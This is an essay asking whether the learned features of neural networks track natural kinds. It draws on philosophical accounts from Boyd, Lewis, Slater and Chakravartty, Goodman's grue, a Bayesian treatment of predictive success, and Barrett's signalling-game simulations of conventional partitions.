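# Natural Kinds and the Learned Features of Predictive Models

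## What would it mean for a learned feature to track a natural kind?

A natural kind is a grouping whose members belong together because of how the world is, and not only because someone finds the grouping useful. The atoms of beryllium form a natural kind, but the atoms of all elements whose English names begin with "b" do not. Khalidi (2023) uses this example in *Natural Kinds* to contrast "natural" with "arbitrary" or "conventional", and he warns against excluding artefacts and social groups by definition. The phrase goes back to the logician John Venn in the 1860s, but the usual metaphor is much older. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates compares good classification to carving an animal at its joints, and philosophers still call the boundary of a natural kind a "joint".

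A neural network trained to name the animal in a photograph or predict the next word in a text develops internal quantities that group its inputs, and its designers mostly did not choose the groups. Some of the groups look familiar to people who inspect them. Whether a group follows a division in the world, or is one of many that would have allowed equally good predictions, depends on what natural kinds are and on which part of the model we are asking about.

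### How a model sorts its inputs

A zoo might use a small classifier to predict whether an animal needs a tank, an aviary or a paddock, based on a keeper's description x. The classifier first turns x into a list of numbers, h(x). This pattern of internal activity is called the *representation* of x. The classifier then computes its output from those numbers alone: output = g(h(x)). Suppose the list has two numbers and that, after training, a trout, a salmon and a dolphin all get (1, 0), a sparrow and a bat get (0, 1), and a horse gets (0, 0).

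This gives a *partition*, a division of all possible inputs into non-overlapping cells. Two inputs x and x′ share a cell exactly when h(x) = h(x′), so the zoo has three cells: swimmers, flyers and the horse. Because g receives only h(x), no later step can separate the dolphin from the trout.

A *feature* is a single quantity computed from the representation, usually the activity along one direction, f(x) = w · h(x), where w is a list of weights and the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up". With w = (1, 0), the feature is the first number, and its partition has two cells, the swimmers and everything else. Neither a feature nor the output can sort inputs more finely than the representation does, because inputs with the same h(x) also have the same f(x) and the same output.

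A real network may represent each input with thousands of continuous numbers, in which case almost every input has a unique representation. Partitioning inputs by exact match is then nearly useless, because almost every cell contains a single input. Researchers therefore tend to take one feature and divide its range, for instance into "active" and "inactive". They often choose the threshold themselves, which matters when asking whether the division carves nature at its joints.

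If training had given all the swimmers (0, 1) and all the flyers (1, 0), the cells would have contained the same animals and only the labels would have changed. A different partition moves animals between cells. A partition is a *conventional partition* when a different one would have served its users just as well. Different tasks also produce different partitions. If the keeper had trained the program to predict which mothers feed their young on milk, it could have put the dolphin, the bat and the horse in one cell and the trout, the salmon and the sparrow in another. Many people would immediately say that the milk-givers are a real group and the swimmers are not. Some philosophers reject this claim, and those who accept it disagree about why it is true.

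### What philosophers take a natural kind to be

Khalidi distinguishes kinds, which are in the world, from categories, which are part of language and theory, and he points out that nobody can compare the two directly. A learned feature belongs with the categories, so any claim that it tracks a kind depends on an account of what kinds are. Some of these accounts set much stricter conditions than others.

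Essentialism is the strictest account of natural kinds. It holds that each kind has an essence, a set of properties that all and only its members have in every possible world where the kind exists. Many essentialists add that these properties must be intrinsic and microscopic. Electrons, with their particular mass, charge and spin, fit this account very well. A feature that tracked such a kind would have to be active for all and only its members, even in circumstances that the training data never contained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) retells an example of Saul Kripke's in which explorers find animals that look just like tigers but turn out to be reptiles. Kripke argued that people would refuse to call them tigers. A photograph classifier's "tiger" feature would respond to every one of them, and an essentialist would conclude that it had been tracking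 the look of tigers.

Khalidi objects that hardly anything outside physics and chemistry meets the standard. Biologists do not think that each species has its own genetic sequence, and some philosophers of biology deny that any set of properties belongs to all and only the members of a species. He also doubts that scientists could say what evidence would bear on the claim about possible worlds. This doubt applies more strongly to a model, because its training data record only what actually happened.

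Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, took biological species as his model cases. On his account, many kinds are *homeostatic property clusters*, families of properties that often occur together because some causal mechanism keeps them together. No single property has to be present. In species that reproduce sexually, interbreeding is a large part of that mechanism. The borders are vague, and Boyd thinks they should be, because new species arise through intermediate populations, which a sharper definition would hide. If a feature tracked such a kind, its activation could rise gradually near the border, and it could still activate for an albino or a three-legged specimen. It would not track the kind if it followed an outward sign that merely happened to accompany the cluster in the training set.

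Boyd was answering the philosopher Ian Hacking, who held that people, not nature, put things into loose families of this sort. Boyd argued that in many sciences causes hold the cluster together, whatever people decide. He thought that the more people use a category for induction and explanation, the more its definition should depend on facts about the world. So the definition of "gene" should involve little convention, while that of "fish fork" can be largely arbitrary.

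The weak point of this account is its demand for a mechanism. Nobody knows of any mechanism inside an electron that holds its properties together. Khalidi points to the categories male and female, which seem to be unitary kinds across the animal kingdom even though chromosomes determine sex in humans and temperature often does in reptiles. He proposes dropping the demand for a mechanism and requiring only that a kind's properties be causally connected, in any of several patterns.

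Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, drops the causal requirement as well. He argues that a cluster is useful because it is stable, and that it should not matter what produces the stability. He calls the relevant kind of stability "cliquish stability". Let φ be a cluster of properties, say P, Q, R, S and T, and let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be sub-clusters of those properties. The cluster is cliquishly stable when, for many of the sub-clusters φᵢ, a thing that has φᵢ probably has all of φ, and this holds robustly. If P, Q and R form one of these sub-clusters, someone who observes them can expect S and T. The required probability varies from science to science.

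Trained networks seem to fit Slater's account well, since a feature lowers prediction error when a few visible signs indicate the rest. But Slater models robustness on the way laws of nature would still have held if circumstances had been different, and a training set shows only that a correlation did hold. A network can fit it perfectly even if the correlation would have failed in other circumstances.

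Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, counted any class of possible things as a property, however miscellaneous the class. Every partition a network could compute therefore corresponds to some property, so merely saying that a feature corresponds to a property is uninformative. Properties in this abundant sense, Lewis wrote, "carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well". He therefore singled out a small elite of perfectly natural properties. Sharing them makes things resemble one another, and they matter to what things can cause. Other properties are natural to some degree. In an example from Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness*, Lewis would rank being negatively charged as far more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon.

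No feature of an animal classifier will be perfectly natural, so what matters is how natural it is. Lewis only hinted at how to measure this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* reconstructs his hints as a proposal about definition length, on which a property is more natural the more simply it can be defined in terms of perfectly natural ones. By that measure, cats, pencils and puddles are moderately natural, and "bird" is more natural than "bird, or photographed on a Tuesday". The entry leaves open whether the proposal works. Others reject the whole ranking because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* explains, they think it projects human concerns onto the world.

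The philosopher John Dupré's *promiscuous realism* holds that the world contains countless real kinds that cut across one another, so there is no single right way to divide it. Calla lilies and canna lilies are lilies in ordinary speech but fall outside the botanists' genus *Lilium*, and Dupré considers both groupings equally legitimate. He could say the same of grouping animals by whether they swim or by whether they produce milk, two categories that overlap in the dolphin. Magnus (2012), in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, makes a similar case with a pig, which one scientist describes as molecules, another as cells and another as metabolic systems. If they are right, two models can sort the same inputs differently and both follow real divisions, so disagreement between models does not by itself show that either partition is conventional.

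Conventionalists draw the opposite conclusion from the same variety. American and British butchers cut up a cow along different lines, and it would be odd to ask whose cuts are the true ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on natural kinds distinguishes weak and strong forms of this view. Weak conventionalists think that existing classifications are unlikely to match nature's divisions, if there are any, so a successful feature would be useful but probably wouldn't track a natural kind. Strong conventionalists deny that nature has such divisions, so the feature would have nothing to track.

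A feature's dependence on its training task doesn't settle whether it tracks a natural kind. Yet a common argument for conventionalism, which comes up constantly with trained models, relies on that dependence. The zoo classifier sorts by habitat because the zoo wanted to know about enclosures, so its categories are said to reflect the zoo's interests and not the world. Khalidi answers that a category can serve an interest and still pick out a real kind, because discovering what kinds exist is itself an interest people have.

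### Three tests

The metaphysical dispute will not end soon, but most of what these accounts require of a category amounts to three conditions we can check, at least roughly.

*The induction test* is whether the category supports induction to properties it was not built for. Khalidi defines a predicate P as "projectible" relative to Q when one can legitimately infer by induction from "x is P" to "x is Q". One can infer a melting point of 1560 K from "x is beryllium", but nothing of interest from "x has a mass of 1 kg". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives "round and green things" as another class whose members share only what defines it. To test a learned feature, we can train the zoo program on milk alone, then look at properties it never had to predict. The milk-givers all have warm blood and three small bones in each middle ear. The swimmers share little beyond a streamlined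 shape, so they also pass, but less well.

A category can pass the test without being a natural kind. Positively charged things reliably repel one another, but many philosophers would hesitate to call them a kind. Married and unmarried men differ in life expectancy and political views in many societies, even though marriage is a convention. The test excludes arbitrary categories, and a category can be based on convention without being arbitrary. Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" poses a harder problem. It applies to things examined before some future time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far supports "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". New data collected before t cannot favor one hypothesis over the other, and Khalidi suspects that the deepest form of the puzzle has no satisfactory answer.

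*The causal test* is whether the category matches causal structure. Jade fails it because the name covers two distinct minerals. Suppose every fish in a model's training photographs swam in one aquarium with greenish glass. Within that collection, a feature for the green tint would reliably predict gills and scales. The prediction would fail for fish photographed elsewhere, because the tint has no causal connection with being a fish. Discovering this requires changing the conditions, since more photographs from the same aquarium would show the same correlation. Slater requires no particular cause, but the tint would also fail his robustness condition. He and Boyd disagree only about clusters that stay stable with no underlying mechanism.

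*The inquirer test* is whether very different inquirers would need the category. Magnus counts a category as a natural kind for a domain if successful science of that domain cannot do without it, where success includes explanation as well as prediction. Laura Franklin-Hall's related "bottleneck" account considers inquirers with aims and abilities unlike our own. Neither passing nor failing the test is conclusive. Inquirers may agree because they share the same senses or data, and if Dupré is right, a division in nature can be real even if many inquirers never have reason to draw it.

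### Real in the model and real in the world

All three tests concern the grouping and its relation to the world. They don't test whether the model uses the grouping, and the word "feature" makes this easy to miss. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that researchers who study the inner workings of networks use the word sometimes for a part of the model, such as a neuron or a direction of activity, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal part the *vehicle* and what it stands for the *content*. Here, a feature is a quantity in the model, so it is at most a vehicle. We can then ask separately whether the feature is a real unit of the model's computation and whether it corresponds to a real division in the world.

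Whether a feature is part of a network's mechanism and whether it tracks a natural kind are separate questions. Suppose researchers train a network to classify elements by whether their English names begin with "b", and find a single internal direction that becomes active for barium, beryllium, bismuth, boron and the rest. If suppressing activity along that direction ruins the network's answers, the feature is part of the mechanism. But it doesn't track a natural kind, because chemists can't infer an element's chemical properties from the first letter of its name.

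In the converse case, the zoo classifier has a hundred internal numbers instead of two, so h(x) carries plenty of detail that the second step ignores. A researcher trains a probe, a small separate model that reads a quantity off the representation, and it identifies mammals almost without error. When she pushes the activity up and down along the probe's direction, the predicted enclosures do not change. This is unsurprising, since the zoo keeps mammals in tanks, aviaries and paddocks. Mammals are about as good a kind as zoology has, but this model does not use the category to predict enclosures. Williams and colleagues describe a similar dispute about belief in language models. Early probes could detect from a model's activity whether a statement was true, but the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that such a state counts as a belief only if it also drives what the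 model does.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a real unit of a model. They often speak as though a network had one true set of parts, an assumption that Williams and colleagues challenge. Their main example is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild a model's activity from a few active features out of a large dictionary. Depending on the experimenter's settings, it produces fewer, broader features or more numerous, narrower ones, and nobody has a principled way to choose between the results. Many researchers treat this as a defect that better methods will remove. Williams and colleagues instead suggest judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand, and they expect different purposes to call for different decompositions. Philosophers have a similar dispute about whether the world has one correct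 division into kinds. A person can be a pluralist about the parts of networks and an essentialist about chemical elements, or the reverse, because how a model divides into parts is a separate question from how the world divides into kinds.

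## Why might successful prediction be evidence that categories are natural?

Chemists sorted substances into elements long before anyone knew about protons, and many predictions that relied on this sorting came true. This success suggests that the elements are real divisions in the world. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith makes a strong version of this argument in *Inductive Inference and Its Natural Ground* (1993). He writes that if the categories of mature sciences merely grouped things by conspicuous properties that happened to suit our interests, it would be "utterly miraculous" that inductions using them tend to predict accurately.

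Chakravartty, in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, compares the inference from successful prediction to natural categories with the "miracle argument" for scientific realism, which holds that the best explanation of a theory's success is that the things it describes exist. Both arguments depend on there being some reason to think that success would have been unlikely otherwise. Goodman, Quine and Boyd each tried to explain why some categories support induction and others don't, and their explanations support that assumption to different degrees.

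### Grue and entrenchment

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), Nelson Goodman discussed the word "grue", which means green for things examined before time t and blue for everything else. Suppose t is next New Year's Day. If all emeralds are green, the first one dug up in January will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue.

Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is contrived because its definition mentions a time. He introduced a second word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", and could make the same objection to "green".

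Goodman's solution was *entrenchment*. A predicate is entrenched to the extent that people have used it, or another predicate that applies to the same things, to predict unobserved cases. "Green" has a long history of such use and "grue" has almost none. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict, Goodman favours the one with the better entrenched predicate.

Entrenchment describes how people choose between predicates, but it is weak evidence that the chosen ones are natural. If our ancestors had used "grue" instead, their predictions about things examined before t would have succeeded just as often, and "grue" would now be the entrenched word. Collier, in *Formalism, Foundations, and Forecast*, accordingly sees Goodman as turning towards conventionalism. Goodman preferred to speak of kinds that are relevant to one purpose or another. But Hacking (2007) points out in *Natural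 Kinds: Rosy Dawn, Scholastic Twilight* that facts about nature may make a kind relevant. A realist therefore needs to explain why people came to rely on some predicates and not others.

### Natural selection and causal structure

In *Natural Kinds*, W. V. Quine (1969) looked for the explanation in an inborn sense of similarity. On his view, observed cases support a prediction when they are similar to the new case, and two green emeralds are more similar than a green emerald and a blue one that are both grue. Natural selection would have favoured animals whose sense of similarity led them to correct expectations, since those "inveterately wrong in their inductions", Quine wrote, tend to die before they reproduce. The standards of similarity that survived should therefore fit at least some of nature's regularities.

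Quine knew that he was using an inductive theory, Darwin's, to explain why induction works. He accepted this circularity because he thought philosophy had no standpoint outside science. But selection can only act on what has already happened, so before t, an animal that expected emeralds to be grue would have survived as well as one that expected them to be green.

Selection also favours success only at the tasks that ancestors faced. Colour strongly affects how similar things seem to us, and may help an animal find ripe fruit, but the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on natural kinds notes that scientists have found no deep similarity among things of the same colour. Quine thought that people start with this animal sense of similarity and gradually replace it with standards drawn from scientific theory. Zoologists, for instance, can ask how recently two animals' last common ancestor lived instead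 of how alike the animals are.

Boyd explains inductive success through causes, starting from a difficulty he finds in John Locke. Suppose every sample of a substance has so far dissolved in acid because of its microscopic structure. We have reason to expect the next sample to dissolve only if we have reason to think that its structure is similar. If we had drawn the boundaries of the substance arbitrarily, we would have no such reason. Boyd's *accommodation thesis* is therefore that successful induction requires us to "accommodate our categories to the causal structure of the world". Scientists do this by revising definitions as they learn more. Biologists, for example, first defined vertebrates by their spinal column and later relied mainly on descent from a common ancestor.

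The thesis makes a stronger case than Quine's because it applies to any inquirer, whatever its evolutionary history. But Boyd points out that empiricists can accept it too. A realist takes "causal structure" to include hidden mechanisms and causal powers. An empiricist who follows David Hume takes it to mean regular patterns among observable things, and thinks scientists choose good categories because they have learned which sorts of categories worked before. So even if Boyd is right, success shows only that a category fits some pattern in the world, and realists and empiricists can still disagree about what produces that pattern.

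### How much success counts for

Success supports the claim that a category is natural only to the extent that a conventional category would have been less likely to succeed. We can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much. Let N be the hypothesis that a category follows a natural division, C the hypothesis that it is merely conventional, and S the observed success. For simplicity, suppose that exactly one of N and C is true. Then

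P(N | S) / P(C | S) = [P(N) / P(C)] × [P(S | N) / P(S | C)].

The left side is the odds that the category is natural after we observe the success. The first factor on the right is the odds beforehand, and the second is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the success is if the category is natural than if it is not. Kornblith's "miracle" amounts to claiming that P(S | C) is close to zero.

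Suppose the zoo program from the previous section is now trained to predict which mothers feed their young on milk. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that a natural category would have a 0.99 chance of reaching high accuracy and a conventional one a 0.95 chance. The chances are close because training discards groupings that predict badly, so those that remain will usually do well whether or not they are natural. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so seeing high accuracy would raise someone's confidence that the category is natural from 50% to about 51%.

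Next, the induction test checks whether the category also predicts warm blood and middle-ear bones, which played no part in training. Suppose that, among categories that did well in training, a natural one has a 0.8 chance of passing this test and a conventional one a 0.1 chance. A pass multiplies the odds that the category is natural by eight, so even odds become 8 to 1, or about 89%. A sceptic who started at 1 to 20 would move to 8 to 20, or about 29%. A failure has a probability of 0.2 for a natural category and 0.9 for a conventional one, so it would have divided the odds by 4.5.

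| Evidence (invented numbers) | If natural | If conventional | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the trained task | 0.99 | 0.95 | multiplied by about 1.04 |
| Success on properties outside the task | 0.8 | 0.1 | multiplied by 8 |
| Failure on properties outside the task | 0.2 | 0.9 | divided by 4.5 |

The probability that a model would predict successfully if its categories were conventional is usually the hardest to justify. It can be as high as 1 on the trained task, because a conventional partition can evolve together with a perfect predictor in the philosopher Jeffrey Barrett's signalling games. For "green" and "grue", the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 on all evidence gathered before time t, so anyone who favours "green" needs other reasons.

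Even the 0.1 for properties outside the task may be too low. A category can support successful predictions just because it lies inside a natural kind. All mammals whose English names begin with "b" have warm blood and the usual ear bones, so inductions from one "b" mammal to another will succeed as reliably as inductions across mammals in general. To detect this, we also have to check things outside the category. A horse has the same warm blood and ear bones as a bat or a baboon, so these properties extend beyond the "b" mammals.

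A grouping based on a single trait may also support more predictions than expected. Chakravartty cites work by David Ludwig on indigenous classifications that put bats with birds. The two groups share light bones, a keeled breastbone and a high metabolism, and both disperse seeds. The zoo program's original category of flyers would therefore support several inductions unrelated to choosing an enclosure. Dupré could say that flyers are another real kind. Anyone who disagrees must accept that conventional categories pass such tests more often than the example implied.

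Successful predictions are not always independent pieces of evidence. Once we know that a category matches the mammals closely enough to predict warm blood, we should expect it to predict fur and ear bones too, whether it is natural or only a "b" mammal sort of grouping. Multiplying the odds by eight for each success would therefore be a mistake.

The same kind of calculation applies to agreement between inquirers. Slater and Borghini, in *Lessons from the Scientific Butchery*, quote the biologist Ernst Mayr, who was impressed that people in the mountains of New Guinea recognised the same species as a Western scientist. They present such agreement, together with the usefulness of the categories in science, as a compelling reason to believe in natural kinds. But the villagers and the scientist had the same senses, so they might well have agreed even on a grouping that was merely conspicuous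 to humans.

### The ugly duckling theorem

In the example, we assumed that warm blood and ear bones were the right properties to test. The physicist Satosi Watanabe's *ugly duckling theorem*, published in *Knowing and Guessing* (1969), shows why this choice matters. It implies that if we count every possible property equally, any two distinct objects share the same number of properties, so a swan is as similar to a duck as one duck is to another.

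If every set drawn from the zoo's trout, salmon, dolphin, sparrow, bat and horse counts as a property, however miscellaneous, there are 2⁶ = 64 properties, because each animal is either in a given set or outside it. The trout and the salmon share 2⁴ = 16 of these, because a set that contains both can include or exclude each of the other four animals. The trout and the horse also share 16, by the same calculation. With n animals, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

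Both members of a pair lack another 16 properties, so any two of these animals agree on 32 of the 64. We will therefore be right half the time whether we guess the dolphin's properties from the horse's or from the trout's. If all properties count equally, no category supports induction better than any other.

Quine considered defining similarity by the number of shared properties, but saw that this would work only if not every set corresponded to a property. He thought this restricted notion of a property was no clearer than the notion of a kind. We could weight properties by Lewis's ranking of naturalness, or count only properties with causal effects. But either choice would assume part of what the test was meant to establish.

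The theorem shows that we cannot work out which properties matter more by counting them, though some may still matter more than others. For the zoo program, the 0.8 and the 0.1 make sense only relative to a particular list of properties. A list made up mostly of fins, streamlining and life in water would favour the swimmers over the milk-givers. Researchers should therefore choose the list before they look at the learned category, and give a reason for it that doesn't depend on that category.

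### Successful categories that scientists later dropped

Some scientific successes relied on categories nobody now accepts. Larry Laudan collected many such cases in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). In the eighteenth century, chemists explained burning and rusting as the release of a substance called phlogiston, and they recognised "phlogisticated air" as a kind of air. Chemists dropped both categories when they adopted Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry.

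The ether is a harder case for the realist because the theory made a surprising new prediction that turned out to be correct. Augustin Fresnel treated light as waves in an all-pervading medium, the ether. In 1818 Siméon Denis Poisson showed that Fresnel's theory implied a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow, a result he considered absurd. François Arago then observed the spot. Physicists later abandoned the ether, so correctly predicting something a theory was not built to explain does not guarantee that its central category is real.

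Realists often reply that the parts of old theories responsible for their success survived. Physicists still use wave equations for light, and chemists still group burning with rusting, now as forms of oxidation. Realists can then say that the old chemists grouped the processes correctly but were wrong about what united them. But we identify the surviving parts with hindsight, and someone using a successful category today may not know which part of it later scientists will keep.

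These cases show that P(S | C) is above zero, but not how far above. Ten famous successes with unreal categories would fit a rate of 0.1 if ninety other unreal categories had never predicted anything new. Historians have much less reason to record those failures, so a list of striking successes is a poor guide to the rate.

### Does success favour realism at all?

Chakravartty accepts that inductive success is a mark of kinds, but he thinks that taking it seriously leads away from realism. By "conventionalism" he means the view that a group is a kind only because people recognise it as one. This differs from the claim that a partition is conventional because another would have served as well. A conventionalist in Chakravartty's sense can agree that the world determines which categories work. On this view, mammals have warm blood whatever anyone thinks, but the grouping is a kind only because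 people recognise it. Realists and these conventionalists both expect the category to succeed, so its success is about equally likely on either view and does little to favour one over the other.

He argues against realism from the variety of successful categories. Biologists sort organisms into species by ancestry, by ability to interbreed and by ecological role, and these groups cut across one another. A realist can reply that our interests merely select among kinds that exist anyway. Chakravartty calls this "filtering", as opposed to "constituting", where our interests help to make the kinds. But a realist who takes this view must say which of the many useful categories exist independently of us.

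Chakravartty thinks every answer fails. A realist could restrict the real kinds to those that scientists use, or those whose members share many important properties, but he argues that such standards reflect human preferences, so the realist would be adopting a convention about what to call real. A realist could instead accept every category that supports induction, but that would include money, which exists as money only because people believe it does. Realism was supposed to be about things that do not depend on our believing in them.

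A realist could answer the example of money by requiring that a natural kind's regularities not causally depend on people believing in the kind. If everyone stopped believing in money, the regularities of buying and selling would collapse, but mammals would go on producing milk. This condition excludes money without deferring to scientists or ranking human purposes. Boyd's more general defence is that classifying things can change them only through ordinary causes, as when people respond to the labels others give them, so a chemist does not give atoms new powers just by adopting a new category.

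Chakravartty would reply that this is realism about causes, and that kinds are not an additional item in the world. But he allows that causal relations and clusters of properties can make claims about kinds objectively true. He compares this to denying that tables exist while accepting truths about particles "arranged table-wise". The remaining dispute is whether kinds exist in addition to the structure that makes such claims true. A learned feature can track that structure either way, so his objection weakens a metaphysical theory of kinds much more than it weakens the claim that a feature tracks a real division.

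Ereshefsky and Reydon argue in *The Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds* that a classification of natural kinds must serve the purpose for which scientists introduced it, and must do so because of how the world is. They say this purpose need not be induction. For example, taxonomists who want to map the tree of life may count a newly isolated population as a separate species even though its members still closely resemble the parent species. Chakravartty responds that such categories do support induction, because biologists use them to reconstruct ancestry and explain how populations evolve.

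If Ereshefsky and Reydon are right, natural categories will fail tests of induction more often than we assumed in the zoo example. Suppose we lower a natural category's chance of passing from 0.8 to 0.5 and leave a conventional category's at 0.1. A pass would then multiply the odds that the category is natural by five instead of eight, and a failure would divide them by 1.8 instead of 4.5.

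## Can a purely conventional partition predict perfectly?

Nobody has a good estimate of how often conventional categories succeed in real sciences, but in a simulation we can build a world without natural kinds, let simple learners invent categories, and count how often they do well. Barrett (2007), in *Dynamic Partitioning and the Conventionality of Kinds*, did this with signalling games. His learners often developed a language that worked perfectly, although their world had no natural divisions for its categories to match. He then argued that the same can happen when the learners' task is to predict.

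### Learning to signal with urns

David Lewis introduced signalling games in *Convention* (1969) to study how linguistic conventions could arise. A *signalling game* has a sender, who sees the state of the world, and a receiver, who sees only the sender's signal. In each round, a state occurs at random, the sender sends a signal, and the receiver chooses an act. Each state has one matching act, and the round succeeds if the receiver chooses it.

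The simplest version has two states (A and B), two signals (0 and 1) and two acts. Barrett's learners make their choices by drawing balls from urns. The sender has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball for each signal. The receiver has one urn for each signal, and each urn starts with one ball for each act. When the sender sees state A, it draws a ball from its A urn and sends the signal written on it. The receiver then draws from the urn for that signal and performs the act written on the ball. Both put their balls back. If the round succeeded, each adds another ball of the same type to the urn it drew from, and if it failed, they add nothing.

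Suppose state A comes up first, the sender sends 0, and the receiver happens to choose act A. The sender's A urn now holds two balls for 0 and one for 1, and the receiver's 0 urn holds two balls for act A and one for act B. If state A comes up again, the chance of success is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.61, up from 0.5. If state B comes up instead, signal 0 will lead to act B a third of the time and signal 1 half the time, so rewards tend to push the sender towards using 1 for B. Mathematicians have since proved that when the two states are equally common, the learners reach perfect signalling with probability one.

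Barrett imagines that the Ewoks of *Star Wars* have evolved such a language and say "yub-nub" in peacetime and "glo-wah" in war. For this, they only need to tell the signals apart, let states influence their signals and signals influence their acts, and repeat what has worked. They don't need the innate sense of similarity that Quine thought induction requires, at least if that means having concepts of kinds to reason with.

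The Ewoks' words are conventional, because "yub-nub" could just as well have meant war. But there is only one way to divide two states between two words, so the partition could not have been different. Barrett adds that even this partition reflects the Ewoks more than the world, because the game assumes that the difference between peace and war is what matters to how Ewoks learn. Creatures that learned from other differences would have evolved other categories.

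Larger games do not always end in perfect signalling. Barrett ran each game 1,000 times, with a million rounds per run. With three states and three signals, 9.6% of the runs ended with a success rate below 80%, and with eight states and eight signals, 59.4% did. When the three-state game fails, two signals usually stand for the same state and the third covers the other two states, so the learners succeed only about two-thirds of the time. They can get stuck in this pattern because they are not penalized for failing.

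### Words that cut across one another

When there are more states than words, learners can partition the states in different ways. Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, but only two words. The best possible success rate is two-thirds, and all 200 of Barrett's runs approached it. In one run, the learners might use one word for A and B and the other for C. In another, they might group A with C. The two languages would be equally successful, but a speaker of one could not translate it word for word into the other, which has no word for "A or B".

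A realist could reply that these learners had too few words, and would have named every state if they had had enough. Barrett therefore turned to *syntactic games*, in which learners can identify every state by combining words. The smallest such game has four states and two senders. Each sender sees the state and sends 0 or 1 without knowing what the other sends. The receiver sees both signals, knows who sent which, and has a separate urn for each of the four combinations.

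Suppose the combination 00 has already led to success in state 1. The receiver's 00 urn now favours act 1, so the senders will probably fail if they send 00 in state 2. Combinations whose urns do not yet favour another act will work better. Rewards thus tend to give each state its own combination, even though the senders never communicate. About 73% of 2,000 runs came close to perfect signalling, compared with 78% of 1,000 runs in which a single sender had four signals. The failed runs approached a success rate of about three-quarters, and runs of 100 million rounds did no better overall.

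Barrett then tried eight states and three senders with two words each. Of 1,000 runs, 32.9% finished in the highest band of success rates, where signalling is close to perfect. When he changed the learning rule so that success added three balls and failure removed one, the share rose to 83.9%. Under the same rule, a single sender with eight words reached that band less often, in 77.1% of runs.

In a perfectly successful run, each sender divides the eight states into two groups of four, and the three divisions together identify the state. Barrett gives an example of such a system and imagines that it belongs to the Wookiees, another *Star Wars* species. One sender's words are "blue" and "green", another's are "hot" and "cold", and the third's are "odd" and "even".

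| State | Colour | Temperature | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | hot | odd |
| 2 | blue | cold | even |
| 3 | green | hot | odd |
| 4 | green | hot | even |
| 5 | blue | cold | odd |
| 6 | green | cold | even |
| 7 | green | cold | odd |
| 8 | blue | hot | even |

When the senders say "blue cold even", the listener knows the world is in state 2 and might take a large umbrella to the picnic.

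We can count how many other systems would have worked as well. There are eight possible three-word sentences, and 8! = 40,320 ways to assign them to the eight states. Many of these assignments differ only in their labels. Each of the three senders can swap its two words, which gives 2³ = 8 versions of the same system, and the senders can be put in 3! = 6 orders. Dividing 40,320 by 8 × 6 = 48 leaves 840 different systems of three partitions. There are 35 ways to split eight states into two groups of four, and each appears in 72 of the 840 systems.

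The states in the game differ only in name, so each system is equally likely to evolve. The Wookiees had a 1 in 840 chance of ending up with colour, temperature and parity in their present form. All three are conventional partitions in the sense used in the earlier sections.

Some of Barrett's Wookiees are philosophers who are impressed by how well their language works. They conclude that the world has three basic qualities, then argue about whether these belong to matter or only to appearances. Meanwhile, more practical Wookiees take on harder tasks, and the language changes. It gains a word for "spin", and the colour words may no longer group the states as they used to. The philosophers then decide that the new language is the one that carves nature at its joints.

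Goodman suggested that the entrenchment of a class is some measure of how genuine a kind it is. The Wookiees' original words were thoroughly entrenched, but there were no genuine kinds for them to pick out. Barrett thinks the philosophers can infer only that their language is in equilibrium with the habits of learning that produced it. *Dynamic Partitioning and the Conventionality of Kinds* therefore claims that the apparent natural kinds in a successful language "may be purely conventional".

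### What success does fix

In all 840 systems, the three signals together divide the states into the same eight cells, with one state in each. The combined signals work like the zoo classifier's representation, and each sender's signal works like a single feature. Perfect success determined how the whole representation sorts the states, but not how each feature sorts them.

The Wookiee philosophers could therefore have drawn the safer conclusion that their world contains at least eight different states. The Wookiees could not reliably match eight acts to eight states unless the world really differed in eight ways that their senders could detect. This holds even though, as Barrett would answer, these are just the differences to which Wookiee learning responds, and other creatures might distinguish more or fewer.

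Colour is a real unit in this system for the sender who says "blue" or "green". The receiver, however, has a separate urn for each three-word sentence, so what it learns from "blue cold even" does not help it with "blue hot odd". If it missed the last word and heard only "blue cold", it would have no urn to draw from, even though those two words narrow the possibilities to states 2 and 5. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) proposes two new designs in response to a challenge from Franke and LaCroix about such receivers. One receiver learns from each word separately and could be interpreted as a simple neural network. The other learns from all the available information, including how the words combine.

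With such a receiver, colour could become a real unit for the listener too, but it still would not be a natural kind. As long as the states are equally common and only exact matches earn a reward, the world gives learners no reason to prefer the Wookiees' colours to any other way of splitting the eight states in half.

### From signalling to prediction

Signalling the current state is much simpler than science, so Barrett considers the objection that natural kinds might show up only in the language of our best theories, as Quine hoped. He answers with a *sender-predictor game*, in which the receiver tries to predict the next state. For example, the sender reports "clouds" in the morning, and the receiver predicts afternoon rain and carries an umbrella. The sender's habits form a language, and the receiver's form a theory. Both players learn only from whether the prediction was correct, so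 the language and the theory evolve together.

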